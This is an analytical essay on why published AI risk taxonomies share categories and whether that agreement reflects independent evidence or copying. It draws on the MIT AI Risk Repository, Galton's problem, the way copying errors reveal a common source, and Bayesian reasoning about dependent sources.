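# Why AI risk taxonomies converge, and whether the agreement reflects evidence or copying

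## What AI risk lists are and how far they agree

An AI risk taxonomy is a list that sorts the possible harms of artificial intelligence, or their causes, into categories. Universities, companies, standards bodies and governments have written them. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 74 of them into a public database, the MIT AI Risk Repository. All but five had appeared after 2020. Some taxonomies are standalone research papers, while others are part of a risk framework, a document that sets out what an organisation should assess, prevent or report.

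AI risk lists tend to share the same headings, such as discrimination, privacy, misinformation, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human direction. Convergence means that separate lists come to contain the same categories, whatever the reason. It matters because people treat agreement as evidence. A regulator will probably take a danger more seriously if forty organisations name it than if one does, and whether that is sensible depends on how the forty came to agree.

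### Three families of list

Security lists set out what attackers can do to an AI system. A well-known one comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. The 2025 edition of its top ten risks for applications built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, begins with prompt injection, in which text or other input makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's.

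Governance lists cover risks that organisations and regulators must manage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one in July 2024 for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The NIST list's fourth category is data privacy and its sixth is harmful bias and homogenization, according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026). The auditing firm Eticas built that taxonomy for its own work and mapped it onto 18 other frameworks. Entries in governance lists often correspond to legal duties. For example, Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act addresses bias by regulating the data used to develop high-risk systems.

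Safety lists cover what very capable models might do or enable. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), a list published by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in 2025 has four types of risk: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Loss of control means an AI system acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot readily stop.

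One event can fall under all three families. If an outsider uses prompt injection to pull customer records out of a company's chatbot, the event counts as an attack in a security list, a privacy breach in a governance list, and perhaps misuse in a safety list.

### Risk, hazard, harm and incident

A hazard is a source of danger, such as a language model that has memorised people's home addresses from its training data. Harm is the damage someone suffers, for example from a stalker who obtains an address. Risk is the possibility that the hazard leads to the harm. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, so the memorised addresses lead to an incident only if the model reveals one and somebody records the event.

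Slattery and colleagues adopt a definition of risk from the Society for Risk Analysis, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", and apply it to developing or deploying AI. When their database held 65 documents, they found only eight that defined risk. Most of the eight combined the probability of a harm with its severity, one defined risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and one defined it as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Under this last definition, a dangerous model that nobody can reach is a hazard but carries no risk, because exposure is zero.

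Lists also mix harms with their causes and the ways they come about. Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticize catalogues that put "dataset bias" (a way harm comes about) next to "discriminatory outcomes" (the harm) and "lack of team diversity" (a possible cause). Two lists can therefore describe the same problem without sharing an entry.

Most AI risk lists show only which risks their compilers thought worth including. A few, like OWASP's top ten, also rank their entries. Slattery and colleagues state that their database does not capture the likelihood or severity of risks, or the interactions between them. The share of lists that include a risk does not measure how likely that risk is.

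An entry in a risk list, such as "leakage of personal data", leaves open how to test for the risk and what rate counts as severe. Galdon Clavell and colleagues used published test results for a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to see how often the model revealed email addresses placed in its input. It never did so when the prompt contained no example of a model disclosing such data, but it did so 51% of the time with one example and 84% with three. The auditors then had to decide how bad each rate was. They set their worst severity level to begin at 60% for data a user had supplied, but at 30% for data memorised in training, because the user doesn't know that the second kind of exposure exists.

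### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The Repository's team, mostly at MIT and the University of Queensland, registered a protocol in April 2024. They searched the Scopus index and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that combined AI, a word for risk, and a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy". Citation searches and expert suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. The team screened them using software that learned from each decision and put the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after 7,945, when further screening seemed unlikely to find anything relevant. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

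Slattery and colleagues included only documents that proposed their own broad classification of AI risks. They excluded documents confined to one sector, location or kind of risk, and those that only discussed someone else's taxonomy. This last rule excludes plain repetition, but a list made mostly of borrowed and rearranged categories could still qualify.

*The AI Risk Repository* (2024), the first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, listed 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. The repository grew by 13 taxonomies in December 2024 and nine in April 2025, bringing it to 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies. Nine more in December 2025 brought it to 1,725 risks from 74. Slattery and colleagues first sorted the risks into 23 subdomains and now use 24.

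The database search found only 21 of the 74 documents. Another 13 came from following citations to and from documents already chosen, and the other 40 came from suggestions. The team asked for suggestions from a group that included people who had written lists already in the collection. Documents that cite each other, or whose authors know each other's work, are therefore probably over-represented, so the sample may show more agreement than exists in the field.

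### Agreement on headings and on details

To compare the lists, Slattery and colleagues sorted the extracted risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, a scheme they adapted from an earlier taxonomy of language-model risks. They could place 1,506 of the 1,725 risks. A document counts as covering a domain if it contains at least one risk in it. The shares of documents covering each domain in the 74-document version are as follows.

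| Domain | Documents covering the domain | Most common subdomain | Documents covering that subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | Lack of capability or robustness | 56% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | Inequality and worse employment | 44% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
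| Privacy and security | 67% | Compromise of privacy | 56% |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% |
| Misinformation | 47% | False or misleading information | 37% |

The average document covers 67% of the domains, or between four and five of the seven. Agreement is weaker among the 24 subdomains, of which the median document covers eight, with a range from one to 20. These figures were nearly the same at 65 documents, when the median was also eight and the range was one to 19. Only five subdomains appear in more than half of the documents.

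The heading "socioeconomic and environmental harm" can hide disagreement about which risks belong under it. This domain is covered by 77% of the documents, but each of its six subdomains is covered by fewer than half. Two of the documents counted in the 77% have no risks in this domain in common. McLean and colleagues' 2023 review of artificial general intelligence covers competitive races between developers and failures of governance, while Stahl and Eke's 2024 paper on the ethics of ChatGPT covers the devaluation of human work and damage to the environment.

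A rough calculation shows that lists agree on domains largely because the domains are broad. The chance that two documents drawn at random both cover a given domain is about the square of the share of documents that cover it. Adding up these squares gives the expected number of shared domains, which is a little over three, or about two thirds of the domains in either document. Two documents that each covered four or five of the seven domains, chosen at random, would also share about three. For subdomains, the same sum gives about three and a half in common, or two fifths of what a typical document contains, compared with three if the subdomains were chosen at random. The lists therefore agree much less on details, though somewhat more than they would by chance.

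### One word for several risks

Lists that share a term may use it for different risks. Slattery and colleagues borrow a term from psychology, "jingle jangle fallacies", for giving different things one name or one thing several names. Their example is privacy, which in some documents means that a model may leak sensitive information from its training data and in others means freedom from government surveillance. A leak is usually an engineering failure, while surveillance is deliberate, and a fix for one does little about the other. The Repository's scheme puts leaks under privacy and security but surveillance under malicious actors, so someone counting the word "privacy" would find agreement where someone counting subdomains would find two separate risks.

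Descriptions of the narrower risk, the loss of sensitive information, also differ. Of the entries Slattery and colleagues placed in that subdomain, 60% attribute the loss to the AI system and 26% to people, while the rest attribute it to an interaction of the two or are unclear. Just over half describe the loss as unintended, 13% describe it as deliberate, and about a third do not specify. Entries on fraud and scams are far more consistent, with 81% identifying people as the cause.

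Lists are more likely to mean the same thing by a risk when it is tightly defined. When Galdon Clavell and colleagues mapped leakage of personal data onto seven other frameworks, they judged four to be exact matches, two to be close, and one, a clause on confidentiality attacks in the EU AI Act, to be narrower. These judgements come from one firm's auditors, who call them tentative, but they suggest that several lists mean the same thing here. The seven frameworks are not all independent, however, because one is the MIT Repository, whose compilers had already drawn on three of the others.

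Governments also share a vocabulary, which raises the same problem on a larger scale. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act and a US executive order. They moved a 15-word window through each set of texts and recorded which words appeared in it with "safety". Their score is zero when two words appear together as often as chance predicts and one when they always appear together.

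In the European texts, the word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" (0.52). In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.38), followed by "reliability". In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. European officials ask whether a product meets health and rights standards, American officials ask whether a system will fail in use, and Chinese officials ask how a service affects social order.

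The evidence behind the three results is uneven. "Health" occurs in 975 windows of the European texts, and 715 of those also contain "safety". "Robustness" and "reliability" each occur in just 15 windows of the American texts, which is what a single use of each word would produce if the window advances one word at a time. The Chinese association rests on 135 windows, and some of the contrast with English must arise because one Chinese word has the meanings of two English ones. So the European finding looks solid, but the American one is only a hint. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts may not match what officials do. Still, their comparison is a good reason not to assume that two documents that both promise "AI safety" mean the same thing by it.

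### Three explanations of agreement

Even so, more than half of the documents in the Repository include unfair discrimination, compromised privacy, unreliable performance, cyberattacks and weapons, and large-scale disinformation or surveillance. This agreement may reflect evidence about AI, or the authors may have taken the categories from one another.

The lists may agree because the people who wrote them studied the same systems and read about the same failures. If so, each further list adds evidence, provided that the sources are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated.

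The lists may instead descend from the same sources. An earlier document from which two or more lists took a category is their common ancestor, and any mistake in it passes to all of them. Numbers can be passed on in the same way. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that at least 74 AI risk taxonomies exist, but both their figure and the Repository's come from a single count, the Repository's tally of documents that met its entry criteria.

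Authors who have never read each other may also produce similar lists because they work under the same constraints. A regulator needs categories the law can recognise, a company prefers risks it can test for, and a usable list has to stay short. Auditors at Eticas split an entry when it needs two different test methods, and merge entries they would always test together. Another firm with the same rule and the same tests could end up with similar categories, and the similarity would reflect auditing methods more than which dangers are common or severe.

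A category can appear on many lists for several reasons at once. Disinformation might enter one list because of a real campaign, be copied into ten more that cite the first, and stay in all eleven because a regulation covers it. The count is eleven whatever the reasons, so interpreting it requires some knowledge of where each entry came from.

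## How to tell shared evidence from copying

### Galton's problem

Anthropologists met this difficulty in the 1880s, when they began to count customs. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Edward Tylor tabulated the marriage and family customs of about 350 peoples to see which customs occur together. One was teknonymy, naming a parent after a child, as in "father of Mary". More than thirty peoples had this custom. In 22 cases husbands also lived with their wives' families, where Tylor expected 11 by chance. In 14 cases husbands had to avoid their wives' relatives, where he expected four. Tylor hoped to use such patterns to infer the causes that act on all of humanity.

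The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of the 350 peoples were separate cases. Some might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original" (Galton, quoted in *Neighbours and relatives*, Bromham and Yaxley, 2023). If ten of the 22 peoples inherited both customs from one ancestral society, the customs came together once in that group, not ten times. Galton's problem is that similar customs in two societies are weak evidence of a general cause if one society borrowed from the other.

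Shared surroundings, like shared ancestry, make observations less independent. Countries with more IKEA stores have won more Nobel prizes, but nobody thinks the stores are the cause. Bromham and Yaxley explain that both the stores and the prizes are concentrated in northern Europe, so each Scandinavian country added to the calculation repeats much the same observation. They add that ancestry and surroundings are hard to separate, because neighbours are often relatives too.

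The resulting errors can be large. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no causal link. An ordinary regression should find a false link about 5% of the time. It found one in up to 77% of datasets when neighbouring nations strongly resembled each other, and in up to 36% when culturally related nations did. When the team reanalysed 12 published correlations between real nations, half were compatible with no association. Researchers have known about the problem for more than a century, but only 8% of the 50 highly cited studies of cultural values that the team reviewed included any attempt to correct for it.

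The 74 documents in the MIT AI Risk Repository present the same problem as Tylor's 350 peoples. Forty lists that name the same risk count as forty observations only if their authors identified it independently.

### Shared errors and arbitrary choices

Textual critics reconstruct lost works from surviving copies, so they need to know which scribe copied from which manuscript. Shared mistakes are much more useful for this than shared correct readings, because two careful scribes with different sources will both have the right word.

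The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* gives an example from a commentary by Thomas Aquinas. One manuscript has the word *omnia* ("all"), which the context requires, while two others have *divina* ("divine"). If other differences show that neither of those two was copied from the other, the shared mistake suggests that both descend from a lost manuscript that contained it.

According to the University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant*, an error is telling if several copyists would be unlikely to make it independently and a later copyist could not easily correct it. Some scholars treat this as a matter of degree and give each variant a weight. A skipped repeated word is weak evidence because two tired scribes can easily make the same mistake, and so is an obvious misspelling, which a later scribe will probably correct.

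The same method works on modern documents. In *Read before you cite!* (2002), Simkin and Roychowdhury examined about 4,300 citations of a famous physics paper and found that 196 contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and one appeared 78 times. They put the chance of repeating someone's misprint by accident at one in 10,000 for a four-digit page number. That is too low, since there are only 36 ways to get one digit of a four-digit number wrong, but even at one in 36, 78 identical misprints are far too many for coincidence.

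At least 151 of the 196 authors must therefore have copied the reference from someone else. The other 45 may have looked at the original, so at most 23% did. Using a fuller model of how misprints spread, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated the share at about 20%. They assume that people who copy a reference have not consulted the paper, which will sometimes be wrong. Even so, a document's reference list is an unreliable guide to what its authors read.

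Quotations can carry errors in the same way. A follow-up paper, *Theory of citing* (2011), reports that Hoerman and Nowicke looked for papers that cited a work by Cole and Cole and also quoted a passage from Ortega that appears in that work. They found seven, and six repeated every distortion that Cole and Cole had introduced in the quotation.

AI risk lists contain few mistakes as clear as a wrong page number, but they contain many arbitrary choices, which can also reveal copying. The word "privacy" on two lists is almost no evidence of copying, because any author might think of it. The MIT Repository's separation of data leaks from government surveillance is more useful, because an author could just as reasonably put both under privacy. A second list with the same split, in similar words, would probably have taken it from the Repository or from an earlier source that both used.

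Identical wording is even stronger evidence of copying. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, compared the advice on AI that 35 US states and Puerto Rico have issued to schools. These documents cover teaching as well as risks. Wyoming's reproduces a template word for word from TeachAI, a non-profit education initiative, and West Virginia and Utah adapted the same template. Across all the documents, the team found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 shared sentences that were almost identical in meaning. There were fewer than 6,239 separate borrowings, because the phrases overlap. A copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them.

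Descent is harder to trace when an author mixes several sources. Textual critics call this mixing contamination, and it is common in AI risk lists. Zeng and colleagues extracted the 314 types of risk in their AIR 2024 taxonomy from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, according to Galdon Clavell and colleagues. A family tree of whole lists would be misleading for a document with so many sources, so the history of each category has to be traced separately.

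### How much agreement is worth

Bayes' rule measures the value of a piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by this ratio gives its updated odds.

Suppose a source is three times as likely to list a danger if the danger is serious as if it is minor. Each independent source that lists the danger then multiplies the odds that it is serious by 3. If the odds start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, one source raises them to 3 to 9, or 25%. Five independent sources multiply them by 3⁵ = 243, which gives 27 to 1, or about 96%. But if four of the five copied the first, they would have listed the danger once the first did, whether or not it was serious. Each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the five sources together multiply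 the odds by only 3, and the probability stays at 25%.

Most authors probably copy some entries and judge others independently. Suppose a source lists 60% of serious dangers and 20% of minor ones, again a likelihood ratio of 3. A second author copies the first list's entry half the time and otherwise judges independently, with the same accuracy. The second list will repeat the entry with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the danger is serious and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is minor. The repeated entry has a likelihood ratio of about 1.33, so the two lists together multiply the odds that the danger is serious by 4, rather than by 9 as two independent lists would.

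A different calculation shows how quickly dependence reduces the value of a large number of sources. Suppose N sources each estimate the same quantity, such as how often chatbots leak personal data. Their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two sources have correlation ρ. The average of the N estimates then has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be equally precise:

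n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The formula gives these equivalents for two values of ρ.

| Number of sources | Equivalent at ρ = 0.1 | Equivalent at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
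| 74 | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 |

Any number of sources is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, going from 12 sources to 74 adds about an eighth of one independent source.

These values of ρ are illustrative, not measured from AI risk lists. Measuring the real value would be difficult because ρ describes whether lists tend to be wrong together, and someone would have to know which entries are wrong. Two lists may agree on every entry because both are right, and that agreement does not count against their independence. The formula also treats every pair of sources alike, although two security lists are probably more closely related than a security list and an education policy. And it applies to numerical estimates, while a list either includes a risk or doesn't. The formula therefore gives only a rough idea of the discount.

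Errors can be correlated even if nobody copies. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. Two authors who rely on the same newspaper report of a chatbot's failure will both repeat its mistakes, even if neither has seen the other's list.

### Three routes to similarity

*The iron cage revisited*, a sociology paper by DiMaggio and Powell (1983, reprinted in 2000), describes three pressures that lead organisations in the same field to resemble each other. Coercive pressure comes from law, politics and the need to appear legitimate. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because organisations that do not know what to do copy others. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members bring shared standards to the different organisations they work for.

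The state guidance on AI in schools has examples of all three. Data privacy appears in 35 of the 36 documents, and 29 cite FERPA, the federal law on student records. Memon and colleagues suggest that privacy is so common partly because laws on it already exist, which would be coercive pressure. But law probably does not explain all the shared topics, since algorithmic bias also appears in 35 documents and FERPA does not cover it.

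Wyoming's use of the TeachAI template is mimetic, as is Ohio's decision to build on a model from Washington, one of the first states to publish guidance. The evidence of normative pressure is weaker. Of the 22 documents that credit contributors, 20 cite a professional association and nine list one as a contributor. Most of the individual contributors whose employers are known work in schools, school districts or state education departments. People with similar training may well raise similar concerns, but the credits do not show who suggested what.

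Local conditions had little influence on which groups of students states discussed. If states were responding to their own conditions, those with many rural residents should be more likely to discuss rural students. But the states that discussed them had a median rural population of 16.6%, compared with 28.1% for those that did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Memon and colleagues also found no clear relationship for English learners or students with disabilities. Tribal and Indigenous students were the exception. The median Native share of enrolment was 10.3% in states that discussed them and 0.4% in states that did not. With only 36 documents, the tests could miss modest effects, but most of the agreement still seems to have come from something other than local conditions.

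The pressures sometimes conflict. *Reconfiguring Digital Accountability* (2025) describes how a company may be legally required to keep its decisions traceable, yet be tempted to follow industry leaders in adopting an efficient but opaque AI audit tool.

Organisations with the same task also do not always become more alike over time. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared the public registers in which governments list the AI systems they use. For each pair of registers, they divided the number of fields that both had by the number that at least one had. Pairs launched within two years of each other averaged 0.54 and pairs launched further apart averaged 0.50, which is no clear sign of convergence. Every register recorded the name of each system and the organisation responsible for it, but anyone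 listing AI systems would need those two fields even without a model to copy.

For this reason, Das and Guha say that similarity alone cannot establish borrowing. They write that researchers would need evidence of relationships among the governments that adopted a design to identify how it spread. This evidence could include a borrowed template, technical assistance, a shared professional network, or policymakers' design decisions. Their comparison measured similarity and did not test for these relationships.

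The three pressures only partly match the three explanations of agreement. A law imposes a shared constraint, and copying a template creates common descent. A profession can create common descent by handing down an old list of risks, or impose a shared constraint by teaching a testing method that limits which risks its members can include. None of the three pressures requires anyone to look at incidents.

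### What copying does and does not change

A copied category can still describe a real risk. In the odds calculation, a pure copy multiplies the odds by 1, so an extra list that only copies the category gives a reader no reason to be more or less confident in it. Direct evidence for the risk still counts. For example, the tests in which GPT-4 disclosed email addresses are evidence that models can leak personal data, regardless of who listed that risk first.

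Borrowed categories can add evidence if the author tests each one and removes those that fail. That author is then a partly independent source, because a false category is less likely to survive testing. It therefore helps to know which categories an author rejected, but few lists include them.

Authors can also agree because they understand the same technology. Language models learn to produce likely text, and likely text is sometimes false. Anyone who knows this can predict, without reading another list or hearing of any incident, that chatbots will misinform people. Two authors who reason this way have a good reason to agree, but their agreement is much better evidence that the harm can happen than that it happens often. They may also make related errors if they misunderstand how the models work in the same way.

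Auditors need categories they can test, so those who use the same tests may agree on what to leave out as well as on how to divide what they include. If nobody knows how to test for a danger, every auditor's list may omit it, and its absence would not be evidence about whether the danger is real.

### Five tests

Five things help to tell shared evidence from copying: records of which taxonomies drew on earlier ones, arbitrary choices that taxonomies share, their timing relative to incidents, how they respond to new data, and how well they predict.

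The most direct evidence of copying is an explicit statement of where the material came from. Some authors describe the sources of their categories in a methods section, and Wisconsin's school guidance labels material as "borrowed from" Washington. Ordinary citations are weaker evidence. Memon and colleagues counted 61 cases of one state's guidance citing another state's work, and in 53 of them the citing state only pointed readers to a document, without taking anything specific from it. A missing citation does not show that a list is independent either, since an author can borrow without citing.

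When taxonomies don't state where their categories came from, the arbitrary choices they share can be evidence of copying. This evidence is stronger when the author had more reasonable alternatives. Seven headings can appear in 5,040 orders, so two lists with the same seven in the same order almost certainly share a source, unless a rule such as alphabetical order explains the match. A law can also dictate an order or a phrase. People who vote on a new edition of a security list may already know the old one, so their votes may not be independent of it.

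The timing of an entry relative to incidents helps show what prompted it. If a category appears in several unrelated lists soon after a well-known incident, the authors may have been responding to the incident. If it spreads after an influential list includes it, with no change in the incidents, copying is more likely. The two can be hard to tell apart, because one author may react to an incident and others may copy that author. In the school guidance, half of the documents discuss deepfakes and 22% discuss AI companion apps, and most of these were issued or updated in 2026. The states may have been responding to new products or reading each other's updates. An early document is also not necessarily a source for later ones. California published its guidance in September 2023, a month after Oregon published the first, but only four states cite California's.

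Researchers can test a risk list by sorting new material without using its categories and then comparing the results with the list. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) did this with a fixed list of ten risks that it had used to classify companies' annual reports. The researchers had a model write its own labels for 100 mentions of AI risk. It labelled 96 of them, producing 107 labels, which the researchers merged by hand into eight themes. Six themes matched categories on the list, the other two came close, and nothing suggested a missing category. This gives the list some support, but four of its ten categories did not appear in the sample, and the familiar categories could easily have influenced how the researchers merged the labels. The companies may also have taken the vocabulary in their reports from existing risk lists.

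One way to tell shared evidence from copying is to see whether taxonomies change when AI is used in a new setting. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorted the risks of AI agents at work into 15 categories and looked for them in ten established classifications. Nine of the ten fully covered discriminatory outcomes and seven fully covered physical risks, but coverage was much weaker for the organisational and operational risks that arise when agents enter a workplace. The classifications were therefore incomplete despite their agreement. Adding the missing risks as evidence accumulates would suggest that their developers respond to evidence, while repeating the same headings would suggest copying.

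Successful prediction is the hardest test to pass by copying, because an author cannot copy an event that has not yet happened. Tylor had tried a similar test. Some Australian peoples required husbands to avoid their wives' parents even though couples lived with the husband's family. Tylor reasoned that these peoples must recently have lived with the wife's family, and suggested that Alfred Howitt, an authority on Australia, look for evidence. Howitt found some and replied that the guess was right. The evidence was new, although Howitt knew what Tylor hoped to find.

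An AI risk list successfully predicts an incident only if the relevant category was in print beforehand and was narrow enough to exclude other events. "Misuse" is too broad because it would fit almost anything a criminal did with a chatbot. Failed predictions also have to be counted, since a long list will get some right by luck, but a rare catastrophe that has not happened yet is not clearly a failed prediction. If forty lists took a successful category from one earlier document, they should be counted together as one correct prediction, credited to that document.

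## How categories pass from paper to paper

The team behind the MIT Repository says it developed its two classification schemes from earlier taxonomies. The first, which sorts risks into seven domains, began as a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who had published an earlier version in 2021. The second, which sorts risks by cause, began as a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, who are outside the project, name the same two sources in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

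### Best-fit synthesis, step by step

Best-fit synthesis is a review method that starts from one existing taxonomy and changes it only where the material does not fit. Reviewers choose a taxonomy, define each of its categories, and try to sort a sample of risks into them. They set aside the risks that fit no category, look for themes among them, and add or rewrite categories to cover those themes. They repeat this with new material until the taxonomy stops changing.

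*The AI Risk Repository* used the Weidinger taxonomy as its starting point partly because it and two related papers were among the most cited in the collection. By March 2025, Google Scholar counted 1,106 citations of the 2021 paper and 668 of the 2022 one. The team also noted that the taxonomy's categories, such as privacy, misinformation and bias, seemed common in other taxonomies. So popularity and existing agreement both influenced the choice.

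One author coded 100 risks, then another 100, then the remaining 577. In the first round, the risks that most often didn't fit were failures of AI systems and attacks on them. The team added a seventh domain for the failures and new entries for the attacks, competitive races and governance failures. After the second round, they reworded labels that applied only to language models and dropped a separate entry on lethal autonomous weapons, which now fall under malicious actors. After the third, they split an entry on AI systems that pursue their own goals, because it mixed what a system does with what it can do.

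| Area in the 2022 Weidinger taxonomy | Domain in the Repository | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Discrimination and toxicity | Hate speech widened to toxic content of all kinds |
| Information hazards | Privacy and security | Leaking and inferring private data became one entry; new entry on attacks against AI systems |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation | New entry on the loss of a shared view of reality |
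| Malicious uses | Malicious actors and misuse | Surveillance joined disinformation; writing code for cyberattacks widened to include weapons and mass harm |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction | New entry on the loss of human agency |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | New entries on competitive dynamics and governance failure |
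| No equivalent | AI system safety, failures and limitations | New domain |

The Repository keeps all six areas of the Weidinger taxonomy but adds substantially to them. Its new domain holds 26% of the risks in the current version, and the new entries on attacks, competition and governance hold about 12% more. More documents cover the new domain (78%) than any other, and they cannot have taken it from the Weidinger taxonomy, which has no such area.

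The Repository's starting taxonomy still affects how much agreement it finds. The team filed each risk under an inherited category if it fitted one, whatever heading the risk's author had used. Two documents that divide up privacy differently can therefore count as agreeing. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that an existing taxonomy acts as a "lens", and they tried to limit the effect by coding the exact words of each document. But a single reviewer coded each risk, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. A synthesis that began with another taxonomy might have produced different headings and rates of agreement.

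The source taxonomy is also among the documents the team counted. The collection includes three papers by Weidinger and colleagues, and the 2021 and 2022 papers cover the same 13 subdomains. The three papers make up a quarter of the 12 documents that cover unequal performance across groups.

The Repository has since more than doubled in size, yet the team has added only one subdomain, on risks from AI systems interacting with each other. That subdomain's description draws heavily on a 2025 paper by Hammond and colleagues. The earlier categories may already have been nearly complete, or reviewers who know a scheme well may find a place in it for almost anything.

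### From eight pathways to three questions

Yampolskiy's taxonomy sorts the ways an AI system might become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, as when a system improves itself). Together these give eight pathways. Using a language model to write fake political news, for example, falls under "on purpose, after deployment".

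Slattery and colleagues chose this taxonomy because it was simple, comprehensive and well defined, and came from the fifth most cited paper they had found. By March 2025 the paper ranked seventeenth in their enlarged collection. A team that began a year later and gave the same weight to citations might have started from a different one.

To code risks with it, the team first split "cause" into two variables, one for whether the danger came from inside or outside the AI system and one for intent. The coders found "cause" too vague, since intent and timing also seemed to be causes, and replaced it with "actor". They later cut each variable to two main options and an "other". An outside expert then objected that "actor" confused AI agents with AI tools, since a gun can kill someone without being an actor. The team changed the word to "entity" in response.

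The final scheme asks three questions about a risk:

- Does a human or an AI system cause it?
- Is it intentional?
- Does it arise before or after deployment?

Only the last question is taken from Yampolskiy almost unchanged. A reader comparing the two schemes might not guess that one is based on the other, so a search for similar wording can miss borrowing as well as suggest it where there was none.

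One later paper makes a small mistake, describing the original taxonomy with the revised scheme's axes. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) says that Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy has three axes: entity, intentionality and timing. Those are the Repository's axes. The mistake suggests that Rao and colleagues took the description from the Repository, though they may also have read the original.

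### Incidents, laws and mitigations

The Repository's categories are now used in several connected projects, described on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page. One classifies incidents in which AI has caused harm, in collaboration with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such incidents. Another, with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), maps laws and other governance documents to the risks they address. A third provides a taxonomy of mitigations, the measures that reduce risks, so that users can match each one to a risk.

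Companies have adopted the categories too. Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance, has a framework that connects more than 100 regulations with over 80 risk scenarios and 100 controls. In a testimonial on the Initiative's website, its head of AI says the Repository gave the company a starting point for its own risk taxonomy. The testimonial is strong evidence of borrowing because it comes from the borrower, though it is a poor guide to the taxonomy's quality.

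A claim of influence is weaker evidence when it comes from the source rather than the borrower. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that their earlier work inspired IBM and Eticas to publish their taxonomies in machine-readable form. Even if both companies agreed, this would show influence on the format of their taxonomies, not that either company took its categories from the earlier work.

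As more projects adopt the Repository's headings, matching headings become less informative. If an incident tracker and a map of laws both use the Repository's list, both will have a category for fraud. The number of incidents or laws in that category is still new information, and it could be zero.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Another common taxonomy divides AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks, but its history is harder to document. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed the structural category in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, where they described the division into accidents and misuse as already prevailing in the field. Any common source of those two categories must therefore be older than their article.

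Misuse means that people use AI unethically, for example by making deepfakes to disrupt an election. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that analysts who use these two categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes. They wanted analysts to also look at how AI changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape AI.

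Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country might fear losing that ability and escalate first in a crisis. The risk of war would rise even though nobody had misused the AI and no system had failed. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

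The original article also shows that an apparent accident can have a structural cause. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. The article therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, including risks that also belong to one of the other two categories.

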